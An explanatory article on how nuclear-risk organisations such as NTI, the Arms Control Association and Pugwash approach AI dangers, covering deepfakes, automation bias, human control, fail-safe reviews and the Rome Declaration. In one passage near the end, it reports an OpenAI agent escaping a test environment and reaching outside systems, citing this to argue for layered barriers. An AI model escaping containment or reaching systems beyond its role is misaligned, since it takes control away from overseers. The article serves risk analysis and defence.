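# Nuclear-risk organisations and the dangers of artificial intelligence

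## What nuclear-risk organisations do, and how AI reached their agenda

Nuclear-risk organisations are private bodies that work mainly to prevent nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons or nuclear terrorism. Most are non-profits staffed by scientists, analysts and former officials. They cannot sign treaties or inspect missile bases, so they study the danger, bring together people from rival countries, and try to persuade the governments that can. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a marginal topic for them until about 2020, but several now run programmes on it.

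### The organisations

The oldest of these organisations is the Federation of American Scientists. Scientists and engineers who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in November 1945 to press for international control of atomic energy. By its own account in *Our History*, the group had nearly 2,500 members by 1948 and had been instrumental in passing the McMahon Act, the law that kept the American arsenal under civilian control. In 1969 it still ran on roughly $7,000 a year and mostly volunteer labour. From the mid-1980s it relied more on professional researchers than on well-known scientists.

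Other Manhattan Project veterans, at the University of Chicago, started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the same year. This media outlet now covers climate change, biosecurity and AI as well as nuclear weapons, and its website has more than 500,000 readers a month, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the clock by judgement rather than measurement. In January 2026 it published the latest setting in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

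The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are named after the fishing village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists met in 1957, including seven from the United States and three from the Soviet Union, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website. Many later participants have held high government office, before or after taking part, so ideas from the meetings can reach officials quickly. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and still arranges Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues. Track 2 talks bring together people from different countries without officials. Officials also attend Track 1.5 talks, but in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing their governments.

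The Arms Control Association, founded in 1971, is an American membership organisation that promotes arms control, meaning agreements between states that limit or regulate weapons and their use, usually with some way to check compliance. It publishes the journal *Arms Control Today* and briefs reporters and policymakers.

Ted Turner, the media magnate, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator from Georgia, founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001. Mimi Hall, NTI's vice president for communications, recounts that a scoping study first examined whether a private organisation could make any difference in a field that governments run. Nunn was the first chief executive. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, later held the post, and Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the Army, took over in November 2025, according to *NTI Welcomes Christine E. Wormuth as President and CEO* (2025).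 NTI has long worked on biological threats too, and its mission statement now adds "emerging technology".

The European Leadership Network draws on former ministers, diplomats and military officers from across Europe. The Institute for Security and Technology is closer to the technology industry and brings engineers and company leaders together with policymakers. Its CATALINK project aims to create a communications system that would keep working between governments in a crisis. The institute also trains mid-career security professionals in AI. In *Two Black Boxes*, Catherine Murphy draws on a week that the first group of trainees spent in the San Francisco Bay Area, and urges AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn much more about each other's subject.

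### How they work

Most of these organisations combine several of the following methods.

- Research: the Federation of American Scientists runs the Nuclear Information Project, which estimates the size of the world's nuclear forces; the Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Federation of American Scientists* carries the project's description of its estimates as the "gold standard".
- Convening: besides the Pugwash meetings between rival countries, there are gatherings across professions, such as the February 2026 roundtable of AI and nuclear experts behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which the Federation held with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI.
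- Demonstration projects: an organisation tries something out on a small scale so that governments can see it work. More than 25 countries take part in a public-private partnership on monitoring and verification that the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts among its projects.
- Public indices: NTI scores countries on nuclear security and on readiness for epidemics, and publishes the results. A quarter of countries in the nuclear index lacked basic cybersecurity measures.
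- Advice to legislators: staff supply analysis and draft proposals to the people who write laws and budgets, as the Federation's founders did over the McMahon Act.
- Advocacy: NTI and the group ReThink Media commissioned a YouGov poll in which 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks, a result that NTI features on its page *Artificial Intelligence*. Advocates paid for the poll, and the wording of such questions can sway the answers.

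The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) uses these methods in sequence. Its analysts look for a gap in security and propose a remedy, and NTI then tries to get large institutions to adopt proven practices. The last step depends on a decision by someone outside NTI, usually a government.

### Nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them

States with nuclear weapons rely on deterrence, trying to prevent an attack by convincing rivals that they would lose more from retaliation than they could gain. The threat only works if a state has second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. Submarines provide much of this capability because they are very hard to find. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former American officials who worked on nuclear arms control, discuss whether future AI could make submarines easy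 to find. If it did, a country could no longer count on its submarines surviving, and might feel pressure in a crisis to fire before it lost them.

Deterrence also depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. A mistake here could be catastrophic, since a false alarm might lead a president to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Much of the worry about AI and nuclear war concerns software in some part of this chain, often far from the launch decision.

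Arms control is meant to make this arrangement less dangerous. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The inspections were a form of verification, which means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up.

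Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, puts more of the blame on President Trump. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Kimball notes that Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement. Washington wanted a deal that included China. China refuses three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

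The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated the old formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball objects that such a dialogue already exists. The three countries, with Britain and France, have held one since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Trump also said after the summit that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, but he did not say what they would be.

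The other main area of work is nonproliferation, the effort to stop more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons. Its main instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-affiliated body in Vienna, checks that no state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

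Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row without one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the breakdown mainly to a sentence about Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites. The treaty's legal obligations still apply, and the next review is due in 2031.

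AI had a small part in these negotiations. The first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, the principle that people and not machines decide on their use. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had removed this reference by the fourth revision, leaving a milder mention of discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. They cut the text down in search of consensus but still failed to adopt it. Even if they had adopted it, it would not have committed anyone to human control.

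Formal arms control has stalled, and some specialists think AI could offer a way to restart it. Perry World House doubts that treaties on the Cold War model can work among three nuclear powers of comparable weight, but observes that alarm about military AI has already produced some modest cooperation. It also thinks the common objection that AI moves too fast for agreements to keep up is overstated, because militaries adopt new technology slowly and their pace matters more than that of the laboratories. The centre is launching a project to look for such agreements, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about them, but its doubts about the treaties are harder to dispute.

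### How AI came onto the agenda

Nuclear specialists were slow to take up AI. Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, recalls in the ChinaTalk conversation that people in the field tended to ask why they should add AI to a long list of practical problems, such as how many weapons the country needed and how to replace ageing ones.

NTI took up the subject through a research fellowship. Jill Hruby, a fellow there from November 2018, began a paper on AI in nuclear-weapon systems with M. Nina Miller, then an intern. They had completed it by July 2021, when the Senate confirmed Hruby as the US under secretary of energy for nuclear security. According to NTI's *New NTI Paper Assesses Benefits and Risks of AI in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, they concluded that whether such AI was good or bad depended on the particular use and on relations between the countries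 concerned. They also thought its adoption looked inevitable, though it seemed to be moving more slowly, or perhaps only more secretly, than in other parts of the military.

*NTI Brings Together Experts to Discuss Implications of AI Technologies* describes a dinner for NTI's board where Hruby, then a serving official, returned to the theme. One worry was what AI might find for people trying to learn about nuclear weapons. Hruby also saw "huge benefits" in using it to catch states or groups trying to build them. In 2024 NTI began a series of innovation talks, now called the *FutureSafe Innovation Forum*. The first featured Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on security in the age of AI.

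NTI turned the commitment into a programme in early 2025. On 30 January its Science and Technology Advisory Group, a panel of experts from universities, government and business, met in Washington. Its five themes, according to *NTI Advances Agenda to Tackle Future Challenges*, were AI and nuclear policy, the uncertainty that AI brings to nuclear decisions, biosecurity, space technology and the global effects of nuclear use. Around the same time NTI launched FutureSafe, a programme on AI and other emerging technologies. Its head is Dimitri Kusnezov, a theoretical physicist who was under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security until that January.

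In *Announcing FutureSafe*, NTI explained that it made the move because companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the earlier advances that upset global security. An organisation that speaks only to governments will therefore miss many of the people whose choices matter. FutureSafe's tasks include studying how AI affects the modernisation of nuclear weapons and encouraging new tools for detecting proliferation and verifying agreements. NTI's biosecurity staff contribute work on AI in biology.

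The programme began with structured interviews of specialists in nuclear security, deterrence and new technology. *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* sets out the questions, including which combinations of technologies could lead to nuclear use, which could help prevent it, and who should pay for the remedies. More recently, the Nuclear Threat Initiative has listed projects that use AI directly, such as agents (AI systems that work largely on their own) for measuring nuclear and biological risk in real time.

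The terms "frontier AI" and "compute" come up constantly in these discussions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. Because this hardware is physical, it naturally interests people who have spent careers counting missiles and tracking uranium.

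### Five views of what to do

People in and around these organisations disagree about what work the organisations should do on AI. Some think the first duty is to keep AI from causing nuclear war. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, reflects this view and calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent studies of how someone could use the weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority.

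Another camp would put AI to work for arms control itself, as a means of finding hidden weapons programmes and checking that states keep their agreements. Some would widen the mission to other weapons that AI could help people build, above all biological ones, the concern of NTI's AIxBio Global Forum. (AIxBio is the field's shorthand for the meeting point of AI and the life sciences.)

The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* argues more ambitiously that nuclear experts should help govern AI as a whole and adapt nuclear norms, institutions and verification tools to it. Sceptics think the nuclear model fits AI badly. Companies build AI, anyone with the files can copy a model, and AI is used throughout the economy, none of which is true of a warhead.

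An organisation can hold several of these views at once, as NTI does. But staff and money are limited, and the best use of them depends on three questions of fact: how much AI changes the risk of nuclear war, whether anyone could verify limits on AI as inspectors have verified limits on missiles, and whether private organisations can change what governments and AI companies do.

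## The view that the first duty is to keep AI from causing nuclear war

Nuclear specialists who put this danger first argue that people can recover from most mistakes they make with AI, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that began by mistake. They add that few AI researchers know how warning systems, alert levels and launch procedures work, whereas the nuclear-risk organisations have studied them for decades. Their argument also doesn't depend on how capable AI will become, because a system could lead to nuclear war by giving false information to the person who controls the missiles, without taking control of them itself.

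NTI, the Arms Control Association, the Institute for Security and Technology and several contributors to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argue for versions of this view. NTI's FutureSafe programme gives the fullest account.

### The FutureSafe study

For NTI, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. They put six questions to them:

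- How do AI and other new technologies together raise the risk of nuclear use?
- How could they help prevent it?
- In what ways might they make nuclear use more or less likely?
- Are the people in charge taking them into account in their forces, doctrine and policy?
- What deserves more attention, in the United States and elsewhere?
- Who should make the necessary investments and rules?

The interviewees included Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kim Budil, the director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and the writer Cory Doctorow. Shaw and colleagues report the range of answers rather than a consensus, and seldom indicate how many people shared a concern, so the study is better evidence that a danger is plausible than that it is likely. The study is also not fully independent of NTI, because the interviewees included two of its leaders,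 Ernest Moniz and Des Browne, and Ray Rothrock, an investor who helped pay for the work.

Most discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is about software that might take over the launch decision. The FutureSafe team looked instead at how an enemy might turn AI and other commercial technology against nuclear forces and the people who run them, and found three groups of risks.

- Nuclear forces could become vulnerable in new ways, chiefly through attacks on leaders' information and on the staff who operate the weapons.
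- New routes to nuclear use could open. Armed forces now lean on commercial satellites, for example, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them. Shaw and colleagues suggest that Russia, which lacks the people to compete in new technology over the long run, may see nuclear weapons as a way to even the odds.
- More states or terrorist groups could get the bomb. The largest technical barrier is obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Fuelling one big power reactor for a year takes many times the enrichment work that a single bomb requires, so a secret plant can be fairly small. Interviewees worried that AI could help someone find new enrichment methods and hide their use, though they stressed that creating and maintaining an arsenal is still difficult.

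One of the study's two final recommendations to the US Congress is to create a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation, which would examine, among other things, the vulnerability of nuclear staff and networks. The United States expects to spend $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion renewing its nuclear forces, and Shaw and colleagues think it plans mostly to replace Cold War equipment without asking what preventing nuclear war now requires.

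The other recommendation is to bring commercial technology into the nuclear complex faster, through new bodies such as an accelerator modelled on the Space Development Agency. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, whose interviewees feared that fast-moving commercial technology would harm nuclear security. An agency created to speed up adoption would also have little reason to wait for a commission's findings.

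### How AI could lead to nuclear use

A president who receives warning of a missile attack may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. AI can speed up both the fighting and the flow of reports. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for real human judgement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that events could move so quickly that people have to rely on AI to keep up. Software that interprets sensor data sooner can also give leaders more time to think, provided that they do not simply act sooner.

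People are more likely to accept what a machine tells them when they are short of time. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and Kimball notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. In the classic counterexample, from 1983, the Soviet early-warning system wrongly signalled an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear policy analyst, recalls the case in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg summarises in *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*. An officer whose system had been right for years would find it harder to do what Petrov did.

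The best recent example, which involved no nuclear weapons, is an American operation in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Thorne recounts CNN's investigation of it in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. A special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when an official looked more closely and found the error. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war".

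Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. Biddle may overstate how close the two countries came to war. The account rests on unnamed sources, a boarding might not have led to war, and a human check worked in the end. But several people had acted on the report before anyone questioned it, and CNN's sources described such errors as not uncommon.

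The ship case also illustrates the danger of polished briefings, which one of NTI's interviewees raised. A leader under attack chooses from a few options that planners prepared in advance, and usually doesn't know how to adjust them. A language model can produce a detailed, well-written paper on those options in seconds. The leader may then assume that experienced staff have weighed its contents, because until recently a paper of that quality would have taken them days. Kimball similarly worries that machine-made menus of responses may leave out more creative solutions. Such a menu can do harm even if every item is accurate, since a leader in a hurry is unlikely to ask what is missing.

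An enemy could also supply the false information on purpose. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, which makes the president an obvious target for deception. Shaw and colleagues describe three possible aims: to provoke retaliation for an attack that never happened, to make a real attack look like a false alarm, or to make the president doubt that American or allied forces could or would respond. One interviewee feared "good decisions based on bad information". Methods of deception include deepfakes (realistic but false video or audio) and data poisoning (planting false data that an AI system will learn from or analyse).

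Deepfakes have already appeared in wars. In March 2022, one showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media faster than any intelligence service could check it. Neither fake is known to have changed a military decision. Governments can check an online clip against satellites, radars and their own contacts. Dumbacher replies, according to a summary by Dnes.bg, that President Trump sees deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them, and that misleading a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

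FutureSafe's most original concern is that AI could be used against lower-ranking staff. Phones, apps and data brokers record where people go, what they buy and what upsets them. Shaw and colleagues contrast today's missile crews with a meteorologist whom the Air Force posted to Montana in 1969, who usually carried less than $10 and placed one catalogue order a year. Foreign spies could learn very little about such a person. AI could now search commercial data for thousands of people with nuclear duties, then tailor deception, harassment or blackmail to each of them. The usual defence is to screen out unreliable staff, but this assumes that no enemy is trying to make reliable staff unreliable. One interviewee imagined a "digital decimation", in which years of preparation would let an attacker disable a tenth or more of a country's ability to retaliate.

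There is no known example of this. The study relies on analogies, such as the exploding pagers that killed and injured Hezbollah members in 2024, and that attack depended on tampering with a supply chain. A large nuclear power that lost a tenth of its forces could still retaliate. The harm would more likely come from a leader who discovered the campaign in a crisis and could not tell how far it had gone.

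Finally, AI could help conventional weapons threaten nuclear ones. Better sensors and guidance may let non-nuclear missiles destroy targets that once required a nuclear warhead, and groups of drones can reach bombers on the ground. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border, with drones launched from trucks parked nearby. The attack reportedly damaged nuclear-capable aircraft at some of the bases. Such an attack can weaken a country's ability to retaliate, and its commanders may be unable to tell whether the attack is the start of a nuclear strike.

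Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not either in 2025, after what Kimball describes as an Indian attack that used autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting against infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two cases suggest that leaders do not escalate automatically. But both attacks left most of the target country's nuclear forces intact, so they are weak evidence of how a leader who feared losing nearly all of them would respond.

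### The psychology of the decision

The dangers described so far come from bad information or attacks. Psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar who was also one of NTI's 32 interviewees, add the weaknesses of the human mind. In their 2026 Bulletin article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that current AI could set off a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and swamping leaders with information in a crisis.

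The argument builds on earlier work by Slovic and Lin (2020), who observed that people can deliberate rationally but mostly rely on fast, intuitive reactions. Those reactions helped early humans survive and still work well enough in daily life, but they may be the worst way to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, Quist picks out two of the mechanisms they identified. Psychic numbing means that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so a million deaths may feel little worse than a thousand. The prominence effect means that, when values conflict, people tend to choose the one that is easiest to defend. In a nuclear crisis that is likely to be national security, even for a leader who sincerely values the lives of foreign civilians.

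The survey experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), with nearly 3,000 American participants, give this some support. Psychic numbing and related biases made people, particularly those with strongly punitive attitudes, more willing to back nuclear strikes. Participants who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. The participants were members of the public answering questions, not leaders with advisers. Linking these biases to AI is also an inference, though a reasonable one, because people who face more information in less time have to rely more on their intuitions.

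If this is right, keeping a person in charge protects against a machine's errors but not the person's own. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that AI's deceptions and those of the human mind may together make nuclear war inevitable unless countries eliminate nuclear weapons. Slovic sees measures to reduce risk now as steps towards elimination. Others who put this danger first, including many supporters of nuclear deterrence, want these measures but do not want to eliminate the weapons.

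### The promise of human control

Governments have so far responded mainly by promising that people will stay in control. The wording of these promises has varied more than the slogan "human in the loop" suggests.

- In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, urged the United States to affirm publicly its existing policy "that only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also recommended that Washington "seek similar commitments from Russia and China".
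- The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, promised that a human would remain "in the loop". The promise covered "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the president" on whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2018 edition had not mentioned AI, and Shaw and colleagues credit the commission with the change.
- In 2024 Congress described American policy as "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", in a passage quoted on the page for the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*.
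- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The 2022 version is the broadest because it covers the actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Taken literally, it would require a person at every important step between a sensor and the president. The statement with China covers only the decision, so either country could still let machines produce everything its leader reads beforehand.

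American policy has not changed much since. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, found the 2022 wording repeated in the 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. In the same statement, the command promised to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which could add to the time pressure that worries Kimball and NTI. A senior official in the Trump administration has also backed human control. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists found no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how AI should enter nuclear command systems, according to a Politico interview quoted by Futurism.

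Nearly everyone in this camp calls the promise necessary but insufficient. Without it, a country could automate retaliation, and a single software fault could then start a war with no one like Petrov to stop it. Leaders would give up little by agreeing, since hardly any of them want to hand such power to a machine.

One problem is that nobody has settled what the promise means. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments and experts use several competing terms, including "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". It says the lack of a shared understanding holds back common standards. "Human-in-the-loop" covers both a president who deliberates with advisers for ten minutes and an officer who presses "confirm" because that is the recommendation on the screen.

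The deeper objection concerns what happens before the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support. A president could keep full authority over the launch order and still start a war because of a false report. In the case of the Chinese ship, people made every decision, and the operation would have met most definitions of human control.

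Nikita Gryazin, a policy fellow at the European Leadership Network, offers a more demanding definition in the network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). At a minimum, decision-makers must know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. This definition would turn a slogan into something people could test in an exercise. Time is the hardest part to guarantee because it depends partly on the enemy.

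### Fail-safe reviews

NTI's preferred remedy is the fail-safe review, and the United States recently completed one. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, Congress required the secretary of defense to assess the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and the systems around them. The findings are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how well the review dealt with AI or whether anyone acted on it.

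The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) thinks that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before putting it to use. A mechanical lock on a warhead does roughly the same thing every time, whereas a language model may give different answers to similar questions, and its developer may replace it within months. NTI therefore wants reviews to look beyond the command system and find where AI is used across the whole nuclear enterprise and what new weaknesses it brings.

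Gryazin says reviewers should then check whether the existing safeguards still work once AI is present, whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt or override the automated steps. They should also repeat the review as the technology changes.

If an intelligence unit began using a language model to summarise satellite reports, a traditional review would examine the satellites and launch procedures but might never notice the summaries. An AI-informed review would check where the model gets its data, whether readers know that a machine wrote the text, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what happens when the model is switched off. Such a review might well have caught the weakness behind the Chinese ship incident before anyone boarded a helicopter.

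Fail-safe work has the great advantage that a government can start it immediately, without a rival's agreement. In February 2026 the European Leadership Network (2026) published a joint statement in which several networks of former officials and experts supported such work. The signatories came from countries including the United States, France, Ukraine and Australia.

But a review only finds problems, which somebody then has to fix. It can reveal that a president is easy to reach with a deepfake, but it cannot stop an enemy from sending one. It also does not protect against a leader who deliberately chooses war. If the results are secret, the review does little to reassure other countries.

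### Firebreaks, reporting and audits

In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading. Kimball uses the word for automatic barriers inside command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are now working on a project of that name, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. They argue that a decade of research has described the risks well but produced only scattered proposals for reducing them.

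According to the European Leadership Network, the project has three stages. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations will first draw up a list of specific measures. The partners will then use tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, to see whether the measures suit the United States. Finally, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed countries whether the measures could work there. The last stage may be the hardest, because those countries disclose even less about their command systems than the United States does.

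Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* gives an idea of what might go on such a menu:

- stronger authentication, so that a recipient can confirm who sent an order or a report
- technical interlocks, which prevent one action until a separate condition is met
- failures that operators can see and manage
- restrictions on silent software updates, so that a system does not change without its users' knowledge
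- agreements not to attack nuclear command systems
- more openness about what each country uses AI for

Gryazin draws a related lesson from an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The lesson is that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that several layers of barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions beyond their assigned role. The incident does not mean that such an agent could break into a nuclear command network.

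Barriers of this sort work much better against machines that act than against machines that advise. An interlock could stop a faulty program from changing an alert level or passing on an order that nobody had approved. It could not stop a president from believing a persuasive but mistaken briefing, although labels showing where the information came from would help. A barrier could also wrongly block a genuine order, which would weaken deterrence, and military planners will resist any barrier that might do this.

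Kimball would also have military officials report regularly on which AI tools they use in nuclear operations and what they have done about the risks, with independent audits to check that they follow best practice. Legislators could then see, for example, AI spreading from maintenance schedules to threat assessments, and object before the change became routine. Reports and audits would not stop an error during a crisis, and their value would depend largely on how frank the officials are.

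Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Without one, they could confirm that an office had completed its paperwork, but hardly that its AI was safe to rely on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that an April 2025 workshop of policy, military and technology specialists concluded that no existing framework credibly covers the certification and verification of military AI, let alone of AI in nuclear command systems. The institute has since created four working groups, including one on norms and governance. It also wants purpose-built war games to test how decision-support tools and their users perform under stress.

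### The Rome appeal and the proposals to go beyond it

The most prominent public appeal came from an assembly on AI and nuclear war near Rome on 14–16 July 2026. The assembly was inspired by Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and drew more than 200 participants. They included Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear researchers from over 30 institutions, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). More than a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration at Rome's city hall on the final day (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

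The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) holds that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, for fail-safe reviews, and for an end to cyber operations against nuclear command networks. It also asks nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and move away from launch on warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land.

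The appeal goes well beyond nuclear command. The signatories want a time-bound framework for eliminating nuclear weapons. They also want governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, and to forbid fully automated self-improvement of AI unless someone can monitor and halt it. This breadth helped unite a varied group, but it also lets a government praise the declaration while acting only on the parts it likes.

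The proposed treaty would ban "reckless" integration of AI, but every government regards its own use of AI as careful, so the ban would change little until the parties agreed on what it covers. "Meaningful human control", which the treaty is meant to preserve, is just as unclear. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) records that participants kept returning to the difficulty of defining it while AI affects the reliability of information. A treaty with precise terms could rule out automated launch and perhaps some uses of AI in warning systems, but it would not cover the chatbots and data brokers outside the command system, which account for much of the danger NTI describes.

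Gryazin supports the treaty as a goal but proposes measures that countries could adopt while they negotiate. The model is the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War under which European countries, the United States and Canada share military information and announce major exercises in advance. A version for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges of each country's principles on human control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and a set procedure for discussing AI incidents. Gryazin also proposes that governments regularly test their crisis hotlines and set up new ones where none exist. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises already hold talks on reducing risk, and could add human control and AI-generated warnings to the agenda.

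These steps would help most with misunderstandings. A leader who hears a recording of a foreign general announcing a nuclear alert could call the other capital to check. Notice of an exercise would make software, or a tired analyst, less likely to mistake a column of autonomous vehicles for an invasion. Neither measure helps if the other government lies or does not answer. A voluntary exchange of principles could consist of little more than the slogans both sides already use.

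De-alerting is one of the oldest proposals and the one with the widest reach. It means changing nuclear forces so that launching them takes longer, for instance by storing warheads apart from their missiles. Gryazin favours it because it gives leaders time, which helps against almost every danger in this section, including false alarms, deepfakes, hasty trust in a machine and leaders' own gut reactions. It would work even if nobody understood the AI involved. But its critics make a serious point that it would not protect the weapons from attack. Forces that need hours to prepare may be easier to destroy first, and in a crisis two countries might race to put them back on alert. De-alerting is therefore safest for a country whose weapons can survive a first strike, and AI may weaken a country's confidence that its weapons would.

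## The view that AI should be put to work for nuclear arms control

Countries have mostly limited the weapons they could count. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes this pattern in the treaties between Washington and Moscow. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the missiles but did not provide for checking their warheads. New START limited deployed long-range warheads but not shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage. Warheads in bunkers are small and their designs are secret, which makes them harder to check than silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and fairly easy to observe.

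Supporters of using AI for arms control think that cheaper and less intrusive checks would let countries agree on more. Sensors are getting smaller and cheaper, and software can combine readings from many types. One specialist whom NTI interviewed for its FutureSafe study wanted to merge satellite, trade and government data, which are weak separately but "more robust together". Shaw and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could use the handheld laser scanners that estate agents use to model houses. An inspector could scan a nuclear plant on each visit, and software could detect what had changed.

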